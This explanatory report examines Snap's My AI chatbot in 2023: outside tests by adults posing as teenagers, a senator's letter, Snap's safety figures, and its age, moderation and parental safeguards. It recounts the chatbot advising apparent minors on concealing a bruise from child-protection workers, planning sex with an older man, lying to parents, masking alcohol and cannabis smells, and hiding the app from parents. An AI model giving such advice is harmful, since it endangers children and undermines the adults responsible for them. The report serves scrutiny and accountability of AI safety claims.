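# Snap's April 2023 Safety Update on the My AI Chatbot

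## The chatbot, the tests on teenage accounts, and Snap's response

Snapchat is a messaging app for photos, videos and text, made by the American company Snap Inc. and used heavily by teenagers. On 27 February 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot that runs on GPT language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within a month, testers posing as teenagers had published troubling advice from the chatbot, and a US senator had written to Snap's chief executive about the results. Snap responded publicly on 4 April with a short post, *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023), which gave a first figure for how often My AI gave unacceptable answers and listed safeguards. On 19 April the company began giving the chatbot to all Snapchat users.

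### Snapchat and My AI

Snapchat's minimum age is 13, and the app turns away anyone who registers with a date of birth that makes them younger. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, described this procedure in written answers to US senators (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, 2024). Users aged 13 to 17 cannot later change their birthdate to an adult one, but Snapchat relies on users to give their real birthdate when they register. Snap concedes in its investor report that users might lie about their ages, as Vice reported in *Snapchat Jumps on AI Hype Train With Bot That Says the N-Word*. By Spiegel's figures, about 60 million of the roughly 400 million people who used Snapchat on an average day in 2023 were aged 13 to 17.

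Snap first released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, which then cost $3.99 a month. The company sometimes uses the subscription to test new features on its most engaged users before a wider release. Snap had started to consider a generative AI feature only in January 2023, according to *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The launch came less than two months later. Snap planned from the beginning to extend the chatbot to all of its 750 million monthly users, according to *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* (Papachristou, 2023).

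The chatbot appeared at the top of the chat tab, above conversations with friends, and had a profile page like any other user's. Snap's restrictions were meant to keep it away from swearing, violence, sexually explicit content and political opinions. A reporter for The Verge who tried it at launch could not get it to give an inappropriate answer. It also declined to write academic essays.

In its announcement, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), Snap called the feature experimental and warned that it was prone to hallucination, or making things up, and that people could trick it into saying almost anything. The company apologized in advance and told users not to share secrets with the chatbot or rely on its advice.

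### Two tests in March 2023

The first widely shared test came from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the social media industry. On 10 March, its co-founder Tristan Harris posted on Twitter a series of exchanges between My AI and his colleague Aza Raskin. Harris (2023) wrote that Raskin had signed up to Snapchat as a 13-year-old girl. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, preserves the thread as *Report 3000*.

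A Fox News Digital story of 13 April, which Mammoth Times carried as *Snapchat AI chatbot allegedly gave advice to 13-year-old girl*, has the fullest account of the conversation. Writing as the girl, Raskin told the chatbot that she had met someone 18 years older and felt very comfortable with him. My AI replied that this was great to hear, and later suggested that she stay safe and cautious. Raskin then mentioned a trip that would coincide with her thirteenth birthday and asked for advice about having sex for the first time. The chatbot first advised safe sex and waiting until she felt ready, then suggested ways to make the occasion special. According to Harris, it also suggested ways to lie to her parents about the trip.

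Another exchange in the thread concerned a child who might be suffering abuse at home. The user wanted to cover a bruise before a visit from Child Protective Services, the US agencies that investigate harm to children, and to avoid questions about a secret involving a father. My AI explained which make-up would hide the bruise. It added that a child who felt uncomfortable with the social worker's questions could politely leave or change the subject. Harris did not give the user's age, writing only of "a kid".

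Raskin's supposed age came from both the account and the conversation, and the two do not quite match, because a girl about to turn 13 is still 12, too young for Snapchat. The age on the account may not have affected the chatbot's answers. In April Snap described the chatbot's use of birthdates as new, which suggests that in early March My AI could judge a user's age only from their messages.

Geoffrey A. Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, published the second test on 14 March. He posed as a 15-year-old boy and stated that age in the chat. Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat's AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet* summarised the results. My AI gave him advice on how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis when he asked, but noted that the activities might be illegal. It offered to write a school essay, which it had refused to do for The Verge two weeks before. When Fowler said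 his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, it suggested ways to move the app to a device they would not know about.

These few conversations were selected by people looking for failures, so they cannot show how often My AI gave such answers to real teenagers. They do show that the failures took little effort to produce. In the exchanges as reported, both testers posed as minors and asked fairly direct questions, without elaborate prompts to get around the chatbot's rules. In both tests, My AI gave the advice along with warnings about safety or the law.

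Kristi Hines, a news editor, later asked My AI whether a 13-year-old should meet someone offline. The chatbot advised against it and told her to speak to a trusted adult. Hines thought Snap was altering the guardrails for young users. She may have been right, but her question was much plainer than Raskin's, so a good answer to it is weak evidence of how My AI would have handled his conversation a second time.

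Snap's first product announcement after the tests, later in March, was mainly about new controls that let parents block sensitive and suggestive content on Snapchat. Mehta reported in *Snapchat adds new parental controls that block 'sensitive' and 'suggestive' content* that Snap also planned extra tools for the chatbot but had not yet released them. The advocacy group ParentsTogether called on the company to restrict My AI for everyone under 18.

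### How many of the early users were teenagers

The testers were adults, but many people using My AI in those weeks were under 18. Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had access, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. This figure comes from usage data the ICO obtained from Snap when it later investigated the chatbot.

In March 2023 the same age group made up about 25.5% of daily Snapchat+ subscribers in the UK, so teenagers were over-represented among the chatbot's users even compared with subscribers overall. If the two periods are comparable, a teenage subscriber was around 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use My AI on a given day. Teenagers made up a smaller share of all daily Snapchat users in the UK, about 14.5%, though that figure dates from May 2024.

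The ICO blacked out the absolute numbers in its published decision, so the percentages don't show how many British teenagers were involved. Worldwide, Snapchat+ had about 2 million paying members at the time, by Harris's count. The percentages also depend on Snap's age records, which are uncertain because users declare their own birthdates. Still, the March tests probably didn't concern a marginal group of users, since by these figures more than a third of the people talking to My AI on a typical day in the UK were in the age group that Raskin and Fowler were imitating.

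### Senator Bennet's letter

On 21 March Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the chief executives of Snap, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta about the use of generative AI in products popular with children. Bennet (2023) described both tests in some detail, and his footnotes attribute the exchanges about the trip and the bruise to Harris's thread and the one about deleting Snapchat to Fowler's article. The letter therefore added no new evidence about My AI, but it mattered because it turned both criticisms into formal questions from a member of Congress.

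Bennet was particularly critical of Snap, which he accused of having "rushed to enroll American kids and adolescents in its social experiment." He cited a 2022 Pew Research Center survey showing that almost 60% of American teenagers used Snapchat. He asked each company what safety features it had or planned for younger users, and whether it had assessed the possible harms to them before release. He also asked how the companies audited their models, how they collected and kept what young people typed, and how many staff worked on responsible deployment. He requested answers by 28 April.

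Some companies had replied by the start of May. In an interview for Axios' *Sen. Michael Bennet on AI, TikTok and more* (2023), Bennet said they ranged from those still thinking the problem through, not very convincingly in his view, to those that admitted they needed outsiders to look at their work. He did not say which description applied to Snap.

### The April post

Snap had published its account earlier, on 4 April, five weeks after the launch (the company wrote "six weeks"). It reported that it had been reviewing conversations for "non-conforming" language, meaning text that refers to prohibited subjects such as violence, sexually explicit terms or illicit drug use, and that only 0.01% of My AI's responses were non-conforming. My AI was already receiving an age signal based on the user's birthdate, so that it would take age into account even if the user never mentioned it, and detection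 tools were scanning conversations for potentially non-conforming text. Snap was also adding OpenAI's moderation technology, which would help it judge the severity of harmful content and temporarily suspend people who misused the chatbot. In the following weeks, it would let parents see in Family Center, its parental tool, whether and how often their teenagers talked to My AI, provided that both parent and teenager had opted in.

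Snap's April 2023 update is titled *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*. It is easy to confuse with *Early Insights on My AI*, a June 2023 Snap post that covers popular conversation topics and advertising but not the safeguards.

Snap's April post mentioned neither the tests nor the senator. It said the company had learned about the potential for misuse, in many cases from people "trying to trick the chatbot" into breaking its guidelines. A TechCrunch report, republished as LBCI's *Snapchat adds new safeguards around its AI chatbot* (2023), described the new measures alongside the Washington Post's findings and Bennet's letter. The timing makes a connection between the measures and this criticism likely. When Fox News Digital asked about Raskin's conversation the following week, Snap's spokesperson said the company continued to focus on safety and pointed to the April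 post.

The post is only a partly convincing reply to the tests. Raskin and Fowler did deceive the chatbot about who they were, but a real 15-year-old could have typed Fowler's questions in good faith, without any trickery. The age signal also has a weakness. It gives My AI information that a user has left out, but Fowler had stated his age and Raskin had mentioned a thirteenth birthday, and the chatbot gave its advice anyway, so having the user's age was evidently not enough. Much would depend on what Snap had instructed My AI to do with that information, and the company gave no details about this.

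The post also did not cover most of what Bennet had asked. Snap listed its safety features and said it kept messages to My AI until the user deleted them. It did not describe any pre-launch assessment of risks to teenagers or any public audit, or say how many people were working on the problem.

### Release to all users

Snap expanded access to My AI before all the promised measures were in place. On 19 April, nine days before Bennet's deadline, it announced at its Partner Summit in Los Angeles that the chatbot was going to Snapchat users around the world. Spiegel told the audience that the company was "working to establish guardrails" (Sternlicht, 2023, *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*). In the accompanying announcement, *SPS 2023* (2023), Snap called My AI "far from perfect" and said that subscribers were already sending it nearly 2 million messages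 a day.

By the time of this announcement, the age signal was in place. Snap listed the moderation technology among its improvements but still wrote of suspensions in the future tense, and it was only "preparing" to add My AI to Family Center. Teenagers without a subscription therefore got the chatbot before their parents could see whether they were using it. They also couldn't remove it from their chat feed, because only paying subscribers could do so at that point, according to *What is Snapchat AI?* (Tietz, 2023).

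The wider release changed the mix of users. In April, about 13% of My AI's monthly users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, well below the 35.5% of daily users in the subscriber period. The lower share does not mean fewer teenagers were using the chatbot, because the monthly figure counts anyone who used it during April, rather than on an average day, and covers a far larger population. Every Snapchat user in the UK had access from 19 April, so the number of teenagers with My AI at the top of their chats had almost certainly gone up.

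## What the 0.01% figure measured

By the time every Snapchat user had My AI, Snap had published two figures for how often the chatbot's replies followed its rules. In the April post, Snap said that 0.01% of replies were non-conforming. On 19 April, it said that 99.5% of replies conformed to its community guidelines, leaving 0.5% that did not, fifty times the first figure. Snap briefly described its method for the first figure but did not describe one for the second.

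### How Snap could read the conversations

Messages between friends on Snapchat delete by default. Snap says on its privacy page that it does not know what friends send each other except in limited cases, such as when someone reports a message for breaking the rules. But it keeps both sides of a My AI conversation until the user deletes the content or their account, and uses the material for purposes including improving safety and personalizing ads.

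In the April post, Snap justified storing conversations by pointing out that My AI is "not a real friend", and said the history could help make the chatbot more useful and safer. An introductory message told users about the storage before they could start chatting. When My AI launched to all users, Spiegel said that conversations with it "are stored and reviewed to improve the product experience", according to Mediaweek's *Snapchat reveals the future of AI-powered chatbot, My AI* (2023).

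The ICO decision gives more detail, though it describes the arrangements as of November 2023. Snap kept metadata such as IP addresses and timestamps for 180 days. Employees needed individual, short-term approval to read chats, and Snap logged and audited their access. The company also excluded "certain sensitive topics" from long-term storage. If it did so in March, or if it counted only chats that users had not deleted, its analysis could have missed some of the conversations most likely to go wrong.

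### The definition and the result

For the April post, Snap reviewed queries and replies containing "non-conforming" language. It defined this as any text with references to violence, bullying, hate speech, racism, misogyny, illicit drug use, child sexual abuse, sexually explicit terms, derogatory or biased statements, or marginalizing underrepresented groups. The company said Snapchat explicitly prohibits all of this content.

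Snap found one reply in 10,000 to be non-conforming. As an example of the most common failures, it cited My AI repeating inappropriate words in response to users' questions. If this fairly mild fault accounted for most of the total, seriously harmful replies were even rarer than 0.01% by this measure, but Snap gave no breakdown by subject or severity. Repeated swear words are also among the easiest failures for software to find, so they may have been the most common failures Snap detected without being the most common overall.

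The list of subjects omits self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. It also omits alcohol, although Fowler's test in March had included a question about hiding the smell of it. Snap may have put some of these under broader categories such as violence, but the post does not explain how Snap applied the categories.

### What Snap left out

Snap did not say how many replies it had examined, what period they came from, or whether people or software had judged them. It gave no error rates for those judgments and no separate result for teenagers.

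The sample size matters because the reported rate is low. If Snap had drawn 10,000 replies at random and found one non-conforming reply, the true rate could plausibly have been between almost zero and about 0.06%. A million replies with 100 failures would give a much more precise estimate. Snap may have avoided this problem by scanning every reply with software, but then the software's mistakes would affect the result. A program that missed half of all non-conforming replies would report half the true rate. One that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a figure of 0.01% even if My AI never failed.

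It is also unclear whether Snap counted only replies that users saw. According to the ICO, by late 2023 Snap was checking each reply from OpenAI's model against a list of terms and sending the user an error message if it found a match. Such a list should stop a chatbot from repeating obvious swear words. Either this check was not yet running when Snap did its analysis, the list missed some words, or the 0.01% includes replies that users never saw.

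The lack of an age breakdown is a serious flaw in a post about safety for teenagers, who made up more than a third of My AI's daily UK users in this period. Snap's definition also doesn't account for age. The same reply about sex or alcohol may be acceptable for an adult and unacceptable for a 13-year-old.

Snap reported in more detail on other parts of its app. In its *Transparency Report* (2023), it said that 0.02% of views of photos, videos and Stories from January to June 2023 were of content it found to violate its policies. For its false-information figures, Snap rechecked a sample of its moderators' decisions in each country and gave a margin of error. Spiegel told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company also published violation rates for individual categories of harm and the share of users who had seen violating content. The April post does not give the equivalent figure for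 My AI, the share of users who received at least one non-conforming reply.

Snap's 2025 risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers Snapchat as a whole, has a similar problem. Chapman and Steinberg (*Measuring Risk II*, 2026) found that it lacked the data needed to tell whether Snap's safeguards worked.

In April 2023 Snap had more detailed records of My AI's failures than it published. The ICO cites an internal daily log of issues with the chatbot's responses that runs from April to June that year.

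### Harmless references and harmful advice

Read literally, Snap's definition covers far more than bad answers. If My AI tells a user that it cannot help anyone buy cocaine, the reply is non-conforming because it refers to illicit drug use. An accurate summary of a war film would also be non-conforming, because it refers to violence.

Snap probably did not count this way, since the figure would have been higher than 0.01%. Films and games were among the most common topics in My AI conversations, according to the April post, and many of them involve violence. In June Snap estimated that users had held over 1 million conversations about historical events, including both world wars. That is about 0.01% of the 10 billion conversations the estimate was based on. Not all of those conversations would have mentioned violence, and the June data cover a later period, but history is a small topic compared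 with entertainment. Snap's reviewers or software must have set aside many harmless references, or searched for a narrower set of words than the definition suggests, but Snap did not specify which in the post.

A method that looks for prohibited subjects can also miss harmful advice given in innocent words. Tietz reported that in the Center for Humane Technology's test, My AI suggested candles and music, or a special date, for the supposed 13-year-old girl's first sexual experience. None of those words is explicit, but the advice is harmful because of the girl's and the man's ages, which came up elsewhere in the conversation. The same is true of the chatbot's tips on covering a bruise with make-up.

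A person who read the whole conversation could have recognized that it was about child sexual abuse, which is on Snap's list, but a program that scanned each reply separately would probably have missed it. Human reviewers might also have missed it, since Snap said it reviewed queries and replies that contained non-conforming language, and some process had to select those first. The 0.01% figure is therefore of little use in judging the kind of failure that had caused the criticism in March.

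### People trying to trick the chatbot

Snap's statement that it learned of many misuses from people trying to trick My AI is believable as far as it goes. New chatbots attract people who want to make them swear, and repeating a user's inappropriate words is a typical result. Snap issued a public warning at launch, and a later lawsuit by the state of Utah says its employees gave a similar one internally, that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything," according to News From The States, which quotes the complaint.

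But Snap's statement is about where the company learned of problems, not what share of non-conforming replies came from tricks. Snap's method would tend to exaggerate that share. Someone trying to make a chatbot say something obscene usually produces obscene text, which is easy to detect. A bad but politely worded answer to a teenager who sincerely asks for advice is much harder for a scan to find.

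### From a percentage to a number of replies

Snap reported in April that subscribers were sending My AI nearly 2 million messages a day. If each message received one reply and the 0.01% rate applied to all replies, My AI would have produced about 200 non-conforming replies a day.

The 0.01% figure is small for such a large service, but the average includes a great deal of harmless conversation about pets, sports and math homework. Measuring how My AI handled difficult questions would require dividing the failures by the number of risky prompts (messages that could plausibly lead to a harmful answer), which Snap has not published.

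The overall figure of 0.01% is compatible with very different failure rates on risky prompts, depending on how many prompts were risky. As an illustration, suppose that one prompt in 1,000 was risky and that all 200 failures were replies to risky prompts. My AI would then have received 2,000 risky prompts a day and failed on 10% of them. If one prompt in 100 was risky, it would have failed on 1% of them, and if only one in 10,000 was, it would have failed on all of them.

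The overall rate can also improve without any change in safety. If users sent twice as many harmless messages and the same number of risky ones, and only risky prompts produced failures, the percentage of non-conforming replies would fall by about half.

This is why a low overall rate does not contradict the tests in which My AI failed quickly. The testers went straight to risky subjects. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, later did the same using accounts for fictional underage users and found harmful answers easy to reproduce.

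### The 99.5% figure

Snap published the second figure itself, in its 19 April announcement, so it was not a journalist's misreading. The company wrote that "99.5% percent [sic] of My AI responses conform to our community guidelines". Mediaweek quotes Spiegel giving the same number, so the figure is less likely to be a typing error. If My AI sent 2 million replies a day, as assumed above, 0.5% is 10,000 replies that broke the guidelines, compared with 200 non-conforming replies under the April post's measure.

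The illustration of one risky prompt in 1,000 does not fit this rate. At one in 1,000, My AI would have received only 2,000 risky prompts a day, so at least 8,000 of the 10,000 bad replies would have been answers to ordinary questions. Either risky prompts were more common, or My AI often broke the guidelines when answering ordinary questions.

The second possibility is realistic because Snap's community guidelines cover more subjects than its list of non-conforming language. The Transparency Report has categories for spam, weapons and false information. Snap's *California Terms of Service Report*, which covers July to September 2023, also includes impersonation. Snap had acknowledged that My AI made things up. If Snap counted invented facts as false information, they alone could account for much of the gap.

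Snapchat prohibits everything on the April post's list, so a reply that violated one of those prohibitions should count as a failure under both measures. If both figures were accurate and covered the same replies, the 0.01% figure would have left out at least 98% of the guideline violations because they involved something outside that list.

Snap may instead have used a different sample or stricter reviewers the second time. It published too little about either analysis to settle this, so the two percentages are not comparable as they stand and don't show that My AI became fifty times worse in two weeks. The 0.5% figure is more relevant to how often My AI broke Snap's rules, because it refers to the guidelines as a whole, while the 0.01% figure covers a narrower set of subjects.

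### The June post

Snap's June post, *Early Insights on My AI*, has no safety figures. Snap reported that more than 150 million people had sent the chatbot over 10 billion messages by 11 June. If each message received one reply and the earlier rates still held, My AI would have produced about 1 million non-conforming replies by then, and about 50 million that broke the community guidelines. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the earlier rates came from a period when only subscribers had access.

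Most of the June post lists popular subjects, based on users in the US, India, France and Great Britain. Snap counted 65 million conversations about cars, over 46 million about soccer and over 25 million about pets. According to the footnotes, Snap estimated these figures by extrapolating from messages sent in specified periods, mostly in April and May, to a total of 10 billion. Snap calls this total "conversations" in the footnotes but "messages" in the main text, so it is not clear what the topic counts measure. Even so, Snap explained more about how it counted topics than about how it counted non-conforming replies.

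In the post, Snap also described commercial uses for the stored chats it had used to check My AI's safety. Snap sorts users into interest groups for advertisers, which it had previously based on signals such as the content they watched. It now planned to use conversations with My AI to improve those groups, and was developing ways to use commercially oriented chats in the systems that rank content and ads across Snapchat. It was also testing sponsored links within conversations.

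When Utah sued Snap two years later, a spokesperson said the company continued to "regularly monitor and evaluate" My AI. The statement, which Mortensen quoted in a KOAL News report, did not include a newer failure rate.

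## How the moderation, age and parental safeguards work

Snap's April post describes each safeguard in only a few sentences. The most detailed public account of how they work comes from the ICO, which obtained internal documents from Snap and described in its decision how My AI turns a user's message into a reply. The account covers My AI as it worked in the second half of 2023, and the ICO redacted parts of it before publication.

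### From a message to a reply

Users can send My AI text, images or voice notes. Snap forwards each text message to OpenAI, along with the user's recent messages and short summaries of earlier chats, which Snap calls "Memories" and which let the chatbot recall facts about the user. Snap also tells OpenAI whether the user is under 18 and, if the user has given Snapchat access to their location, which city or region they are in. If the user has written a "bio" that gives the chatbot a name and personality, Snap sends that too.

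Snap adds its own written guidelines, which it also calls rules or prompts, for the chatbot. A language model can take such instructions along with a question, so the guidelines are Snap's main way of controlling what OpenAI's model writes. The ICO included examples in its decision but blacked them out.

The model then composes a reply from all of this. In its early risk assessments, Snap used the example of someone asking for the best Mexican food in town. Because the model receives the user's city, it can recommend local places even if the question doesn't name the city. The age information likewise gives the model a fact that the user may have left out.

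Snap then checks the reply against its list of terms and shows the user an error message if it finds a match. The published parts of the decision describe no other check on a text reply at this stage.

My AI responds to certain kinds of content with vetted information and self-help resources. The ICO blacked out the kinds of content that trigger this response, but mental health is probably one of them, because Common Sense Media found that the chatbot brings up Snap's safety resources page when a message seems connected to mental health. This is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction because someone has checked the material in advance. It still depends on Snap's software recognizing the message, and a teenager who describes distress indirectly may not trigger it.

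Snap scans images separately with moderation models and sends a generic response if it detects certain content, the description of which is also blacked out. Snap also looks for messages that suggest the user might want to buy something. It shares these with Microsoft, along with the user's age group and other data, and Microsoft generates an advertisement that appears within the reply. Snap's contract forbids Microsoft from using the data to profile My AI users.

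Snap's current, undated privacy page gives a much shorter description. My AI keeps what users send but uses only the previous 24 hours of content to reply, and it may mention the user's city or the bio they wrote. Snap tells users not to rely on the chatbot's advice, as it did at launch.

### Which company's models run My AI

My AI still ran on OpenAI's GPT models when the ICO issued its decision in May 2024. That September, Snap (2024) announced that it had also begun using Gemini, Google's family of AI models, through Google's cloud service. The announcement was about features for images, video and audio. For example, a user could photograph a street sign abroad and ask for a translation, or film several snacks and ask which was the healthiest. Snap said engagement with photos and videos sent to My AI in the United States had risen to more than 2.5 times its earlier level, based on one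 week of its own data.

As of late 2026, it is unclear from Snap's description of My AI whether OpenAI, Google or another company supplies the model that answers typed questions. Snap did not say that Gemini had replaced GPT for ordinary text conversations, and its current privacy page refers to "service providers" without naming any. Common Sense Media's undated review names only OpenAI.

The supplier matters for safety because several of Snap's safeguards are instructions to a model, and models differ in how reliably they follow instructions. Results from the GPT model of 2023 are therefore only limited evidence about the chatbot that teenagers use now.

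### OpenAI's moderation model

In the April post, Snap said it was adding "Open AI's moderation technology" to its existing tools. It did not name a product, but OpenAI already offered developers a moderation model that fits the description. This model is a classifier, so it sorts text into categories and does not write replies. Developers can send it either a user's message or a chatbot's answer.

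In early 2023, OpenAI's moderation model scored text from 0 to 1 for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with separate scores for hateful threats, sexual content involving minors and graphic violence. It also returned a yes-or-no result for each category and for the text as a whole. The developer decided what to do with the scores and results.

Snap said the technology would help it "assess the severity" of harmful content, but a higher score means the model is more confident that the text belongs in a category, which is not a direct measure of severity. A crude but harmless sexual joke could score higher than a carefully worded attempt to groom a child. To judge severity, Snap would have needed its own rules, such as acting on a fairly low score for sexual content involving minors but requiring a high one for violence.

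The model also had no category for drugs or alcohol at the time. In 2024, OpenAI added a category for advice on illicit acts. If Snap used the standard version in April 2023, the model would have done little to block answers like the one Fowler received about hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis, though Snap's other tools may have covered those subjects.

### Suspending users

Snap planned to use the moderation technology to temporarily suspend people who misused My AI. Such a system normally compares each message's score with a threshold. If one message exceeds the threshold, or several do within a certain period, the software blocks the user's access for a set time.

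Snap has not published its thresholds or said whether a single message is enough for a suspension. It also has not said how long a suspension lasts, whether an employee reviews the decision, or how a user can appeal. At the April 2023 rate of nearly 2 million messages a day, wrongly flagging one harmless message in 1,000 would have produced about 2,000 mistakes a day. Requiring stronger evidence of misuse would reduce these mistakes but let more real abuse through.

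Suspension is a reasonable response to people who try to trick a chatbot into writing obscenities, but it doesn't fix the chatbot's answers, which were the subject of the complaints in March. If a real child had asked how to cover a bruise before a social worker's visit, suspending the child would not have corrected the advice.

Snap could have used the same model to block bad replies, since it can score a chatbot's text as easily as a user's. In the April post, Snap mentioned detection tools that scanned conversations for non-conforming text so that it could "take action", but did not explain what action. The only uses it described for the new moderation technology were assessing content and restricting users.

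Snap did introduce some form of suspension. Common Sense Media's review describes a "time-out" for users when My AI detects abuse but gives no details about the rules. Neither the published text of the ICO's decision nor the My AI section of Snap's current privacy page mentions suspensions.

That section tells users how to report a problem, by pressing and holding on a reply and tapping "Report". Reporting deals with the chatbot's mistakes more directly than suspension does. But it requires a teenager to notice that an answer is bad, which is hardest when the answer is friendly and offers the help they wanted.

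### From a birthdate to an age bucket

The first version of the age signal used the birthdate on the user's account. In a letter to the ICO in July 2023, Snap said it told OpenAI whether a user's stated profile age was between 13 and 17. By November, Snap was describing an "age bucket", which marks whether the user is under 18. Snap assigns it using the lower of the user's declared age and the age Snap has inferred.

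The ICO does not explain how Snap infers age. Snap's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 21 September, says the company may infer it from a user's content or activity. That could include many kinds of evidence. Snap does not publish how accurate its age estimates are.

Using the lower of the declared and inferred ages is a clear improvement on using the birthdate alone. If a 15-year-old has registered as 21 but Snap infers that they are about 16, the chatbot treats them as a minor. A user who has declared an age of 15 stays in the younger group even if Snap infers that they are an adult. The main drawback is that adults whom Snap mistakes for teenagers may get more cautious answers than they need.

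The under-18 category is also very broad. The model receives the same information about a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old unless they mention their age in the chat, though appropriate advice about relationships or alcohol could be quite different for the two.

Snap uses the age bucket to instruct My AI to respond in a safe and age-appropriate way when it discusses sensitive topics and adult behavior, such as drinking. The exact wording of the instruction is not public. "Age-appropriate" could mean refusing to answer, giving basic health information or encouraging the teenager to talk to a parent, and without more specific guidelines the choice is largely up to the model.

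By late 2023, Snap had also designed the notice that people see when they first open My AI for teenagers to understand, and told teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. It had limited the chatbot's usefulness for homework too, partly by making it refuse to write essays.

In its November 2023 risk assessment, Snap rated the risk of My AI showing teenagers inappropriate content, including advertisements, as "high" without safeguards and "medium" with them.

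### Example: a 15-year-old asks about alcohol

A 15-year-old might ask My AI, without mentioning her age, how to get rid of the smell of beer before her parents come home. Without an age signal, the chatbot would have to guess her age from her words. The reference to parents is a clue, but an adult living with their parents could ask the same question.

Under the late-2023 system, if she gave her real birthdate, Snap would send OpenAI her question along with a marker showing that she is under 18 and the instruction to handle alcohol in an age-appropriate way. If the model followed the instruction, it might decline to help her hide the drinking and ask whether she is safe. Snap would check this reply against its list of terms and then send it to her.

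If she had registered as an adult, Snap might still infer that she is a teenager, and the protection would work as before. But if Snap inferred that she was over 18, the model would receive the wrong age and could reasonably treat her as an adult who wants to freshen her breath. Writing "I'm 15" in the chat might correct the mistake, but the published account does not explain what My AI does when a user's message contradicts the age bucket.

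The safeguard can also fail when the age is correct. The chat model might receive the under-18 marker and still suggest mouthwash, clean clothes and an open window. None of those words is an obvious candidate for a list of prohibited terms, so Snap's final check would probably let the reply through. The moderation model of early 2023 probably wouldn't have flagged it either, because alcohol was not one of its categories. The girl's protection would then depend almost entirely on the chat model following one instruction.

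By late 2026, Snap had more ways to find out a user's age. Under its new privacy policy, it may estimate the user's age or ask for verification, depending on the region. It may also use automated tools to decide who should receive "age-appropriate protections", but the policy does not specify whether My AI uses the results.

The 24-hour limit on the chatbot's use of past content makes this information more important. If a girl tells My AI her age on Monday, it may no longer use that message on Wednesday. Snap's age records may then be the only indication that she is a minor, and regulators have doubts about them. The European Commission opened an investigation into Snapchat in March 2026 that covers its reliance on self-declared age, among other subjects, according to EU Reporter's *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*.

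### What parents can see and control

Family Center already let parents see which friends their teenagers were communicating with, and how recently. In April 2023, Snap promised to also show parents whether and how often their teenagers used My AI. Parents would not see the conversations.

Snap had added the feature by 22 November 2023, when it gave the ICO a risk assessment that listed the feature as a safeguard. In describing it, the ICO mentions only whether a teenager is interacting with My AI. A sponsored guide in Today's Parent says that parents can see "if and how often" a teenager chats with My AI, but Snap's current page mentions only whether the teenager has done so. It is therefore uncertain whether the frequency information that Snap promised is still available.

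This view gives parents a reason to start a conversation but little basis for judging whether anything is wrong. In the alcohol example, the girl's parents could learn that she had used the chatbot, but they would see the same thing if she had asked for help with a math problem. They cannot get permission to read either conversation, though some Snap employees can.

A good argument for this limit is that teenagers may want to ask about their health, sexuality or problems at home without their parents reading the question. For a child with an abusive parent, exposure could be dangerous. But the limit also means parents can't check the chatbot's answers unless their children show them.

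Snap later strengthened its parental controls by letting parents turn My AI on or off on a teenager's account through Family Center, as it told the ICO on 13 February 2024. CNN reported that a teenager could still send messages to the disabled chatbot but would receive only a note that it was off. Turning the chatbot off protects against every kind of bad answer, including those that Snap's other safeguards miss, but it also removes the harmless uses, because parents can't block particular subjects.

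Common Sense Media notes that the chatbot is on unless a parent changes the setting. To turn it off, a parent has to know about My AI, set up Family Center and persuade the teenager to accept the link. The setting does not protect teenagers who hide their Snapchat use from their parents, or whose parents take little interest in it.

### How many families use Family Center

Very few families had taken these steps by early 2024. In written answers to US senators, Snap (2024) said that about 200,000 parents used Family Center and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to it. That number of teenagers was equal to about 0.7% of Snapchat's 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17. The share of all teenage users was probably lower, since many users don't open the app every day.

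In a November 2025 court filing cited by Chapman and Steinberg, plaintiffs suing social media companies in the US put enrollment even lower, at less than 0.33% of Snapchat's teenage users. This figure is hard to compare with Snap's numbers because the filing doesn't date it and the supporting document remains under seal. It may come from an earlier period or use a larger count of teenagers. The plaintiffs may also have counted parents instead of their children, since dividing the 200,000 parents by 60 million gives a similar figure.

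Either figure means that more than 99% of teenage users were outside Family Center, so the switch to turn off My AI would have affected fewer than 1% of them even if every linked parent had used it. Snap has not said how many linked parents looked at the My AI information or turned the chatbot off, and its 2025 risk assessment for the EU contains no figures for Family Center use.

Chapman and Steinberg also quote an internal Snap discussion, released in the litigation, that described the initial goal of Family Center as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to." This one remark from a longer discussion does not prove that Snap's staff had no interest in protecting teenagers. It does fit the low enrollment, though, because a company with that goal would have had less reason to make sure that many families used the tool.

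In late 2026, parents who use Family Center can still turn My AI on or off and see whether a teenager has chatted with it, but they can't read the messages. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes the same restrictions in its guide to Snapchat. The guide also describes a newer dashboard that shows parents how much time a teenager has spent on Snapchat over the past seven days, divided among features such as messaging, the camera and Stories. The guide doesn't list My AI among these features, so the dashboard may not show how long their child spent talking to the chatbot.

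## What later tests, regulators and lawsuits found

Most of what is known about My AI's safety after April 2023 comes from a few outside tests, an investigation by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and several US legal actions. The tests are the most direct evidence about the chatbot's answers. The ICO examined Snap's risk assessments, and the US cases rely largely on conversations from before the April post.

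### Tests after the April post

Common Sense Media tested My AI again after an earlier review. The second review is undated, but it mentions the Family Center control that Snap described to the ICO in February 2024, so it probably dates from 2024 or later.

In the first review, My AI gave accounts that modeled underage users advice on sexual intimacy and on where to hide beer. In the second, Common Sense Media could still "easily recreate similar results". Like the March 2023 tests, these reviews show that failures were easy to produce but do not show how common they were.

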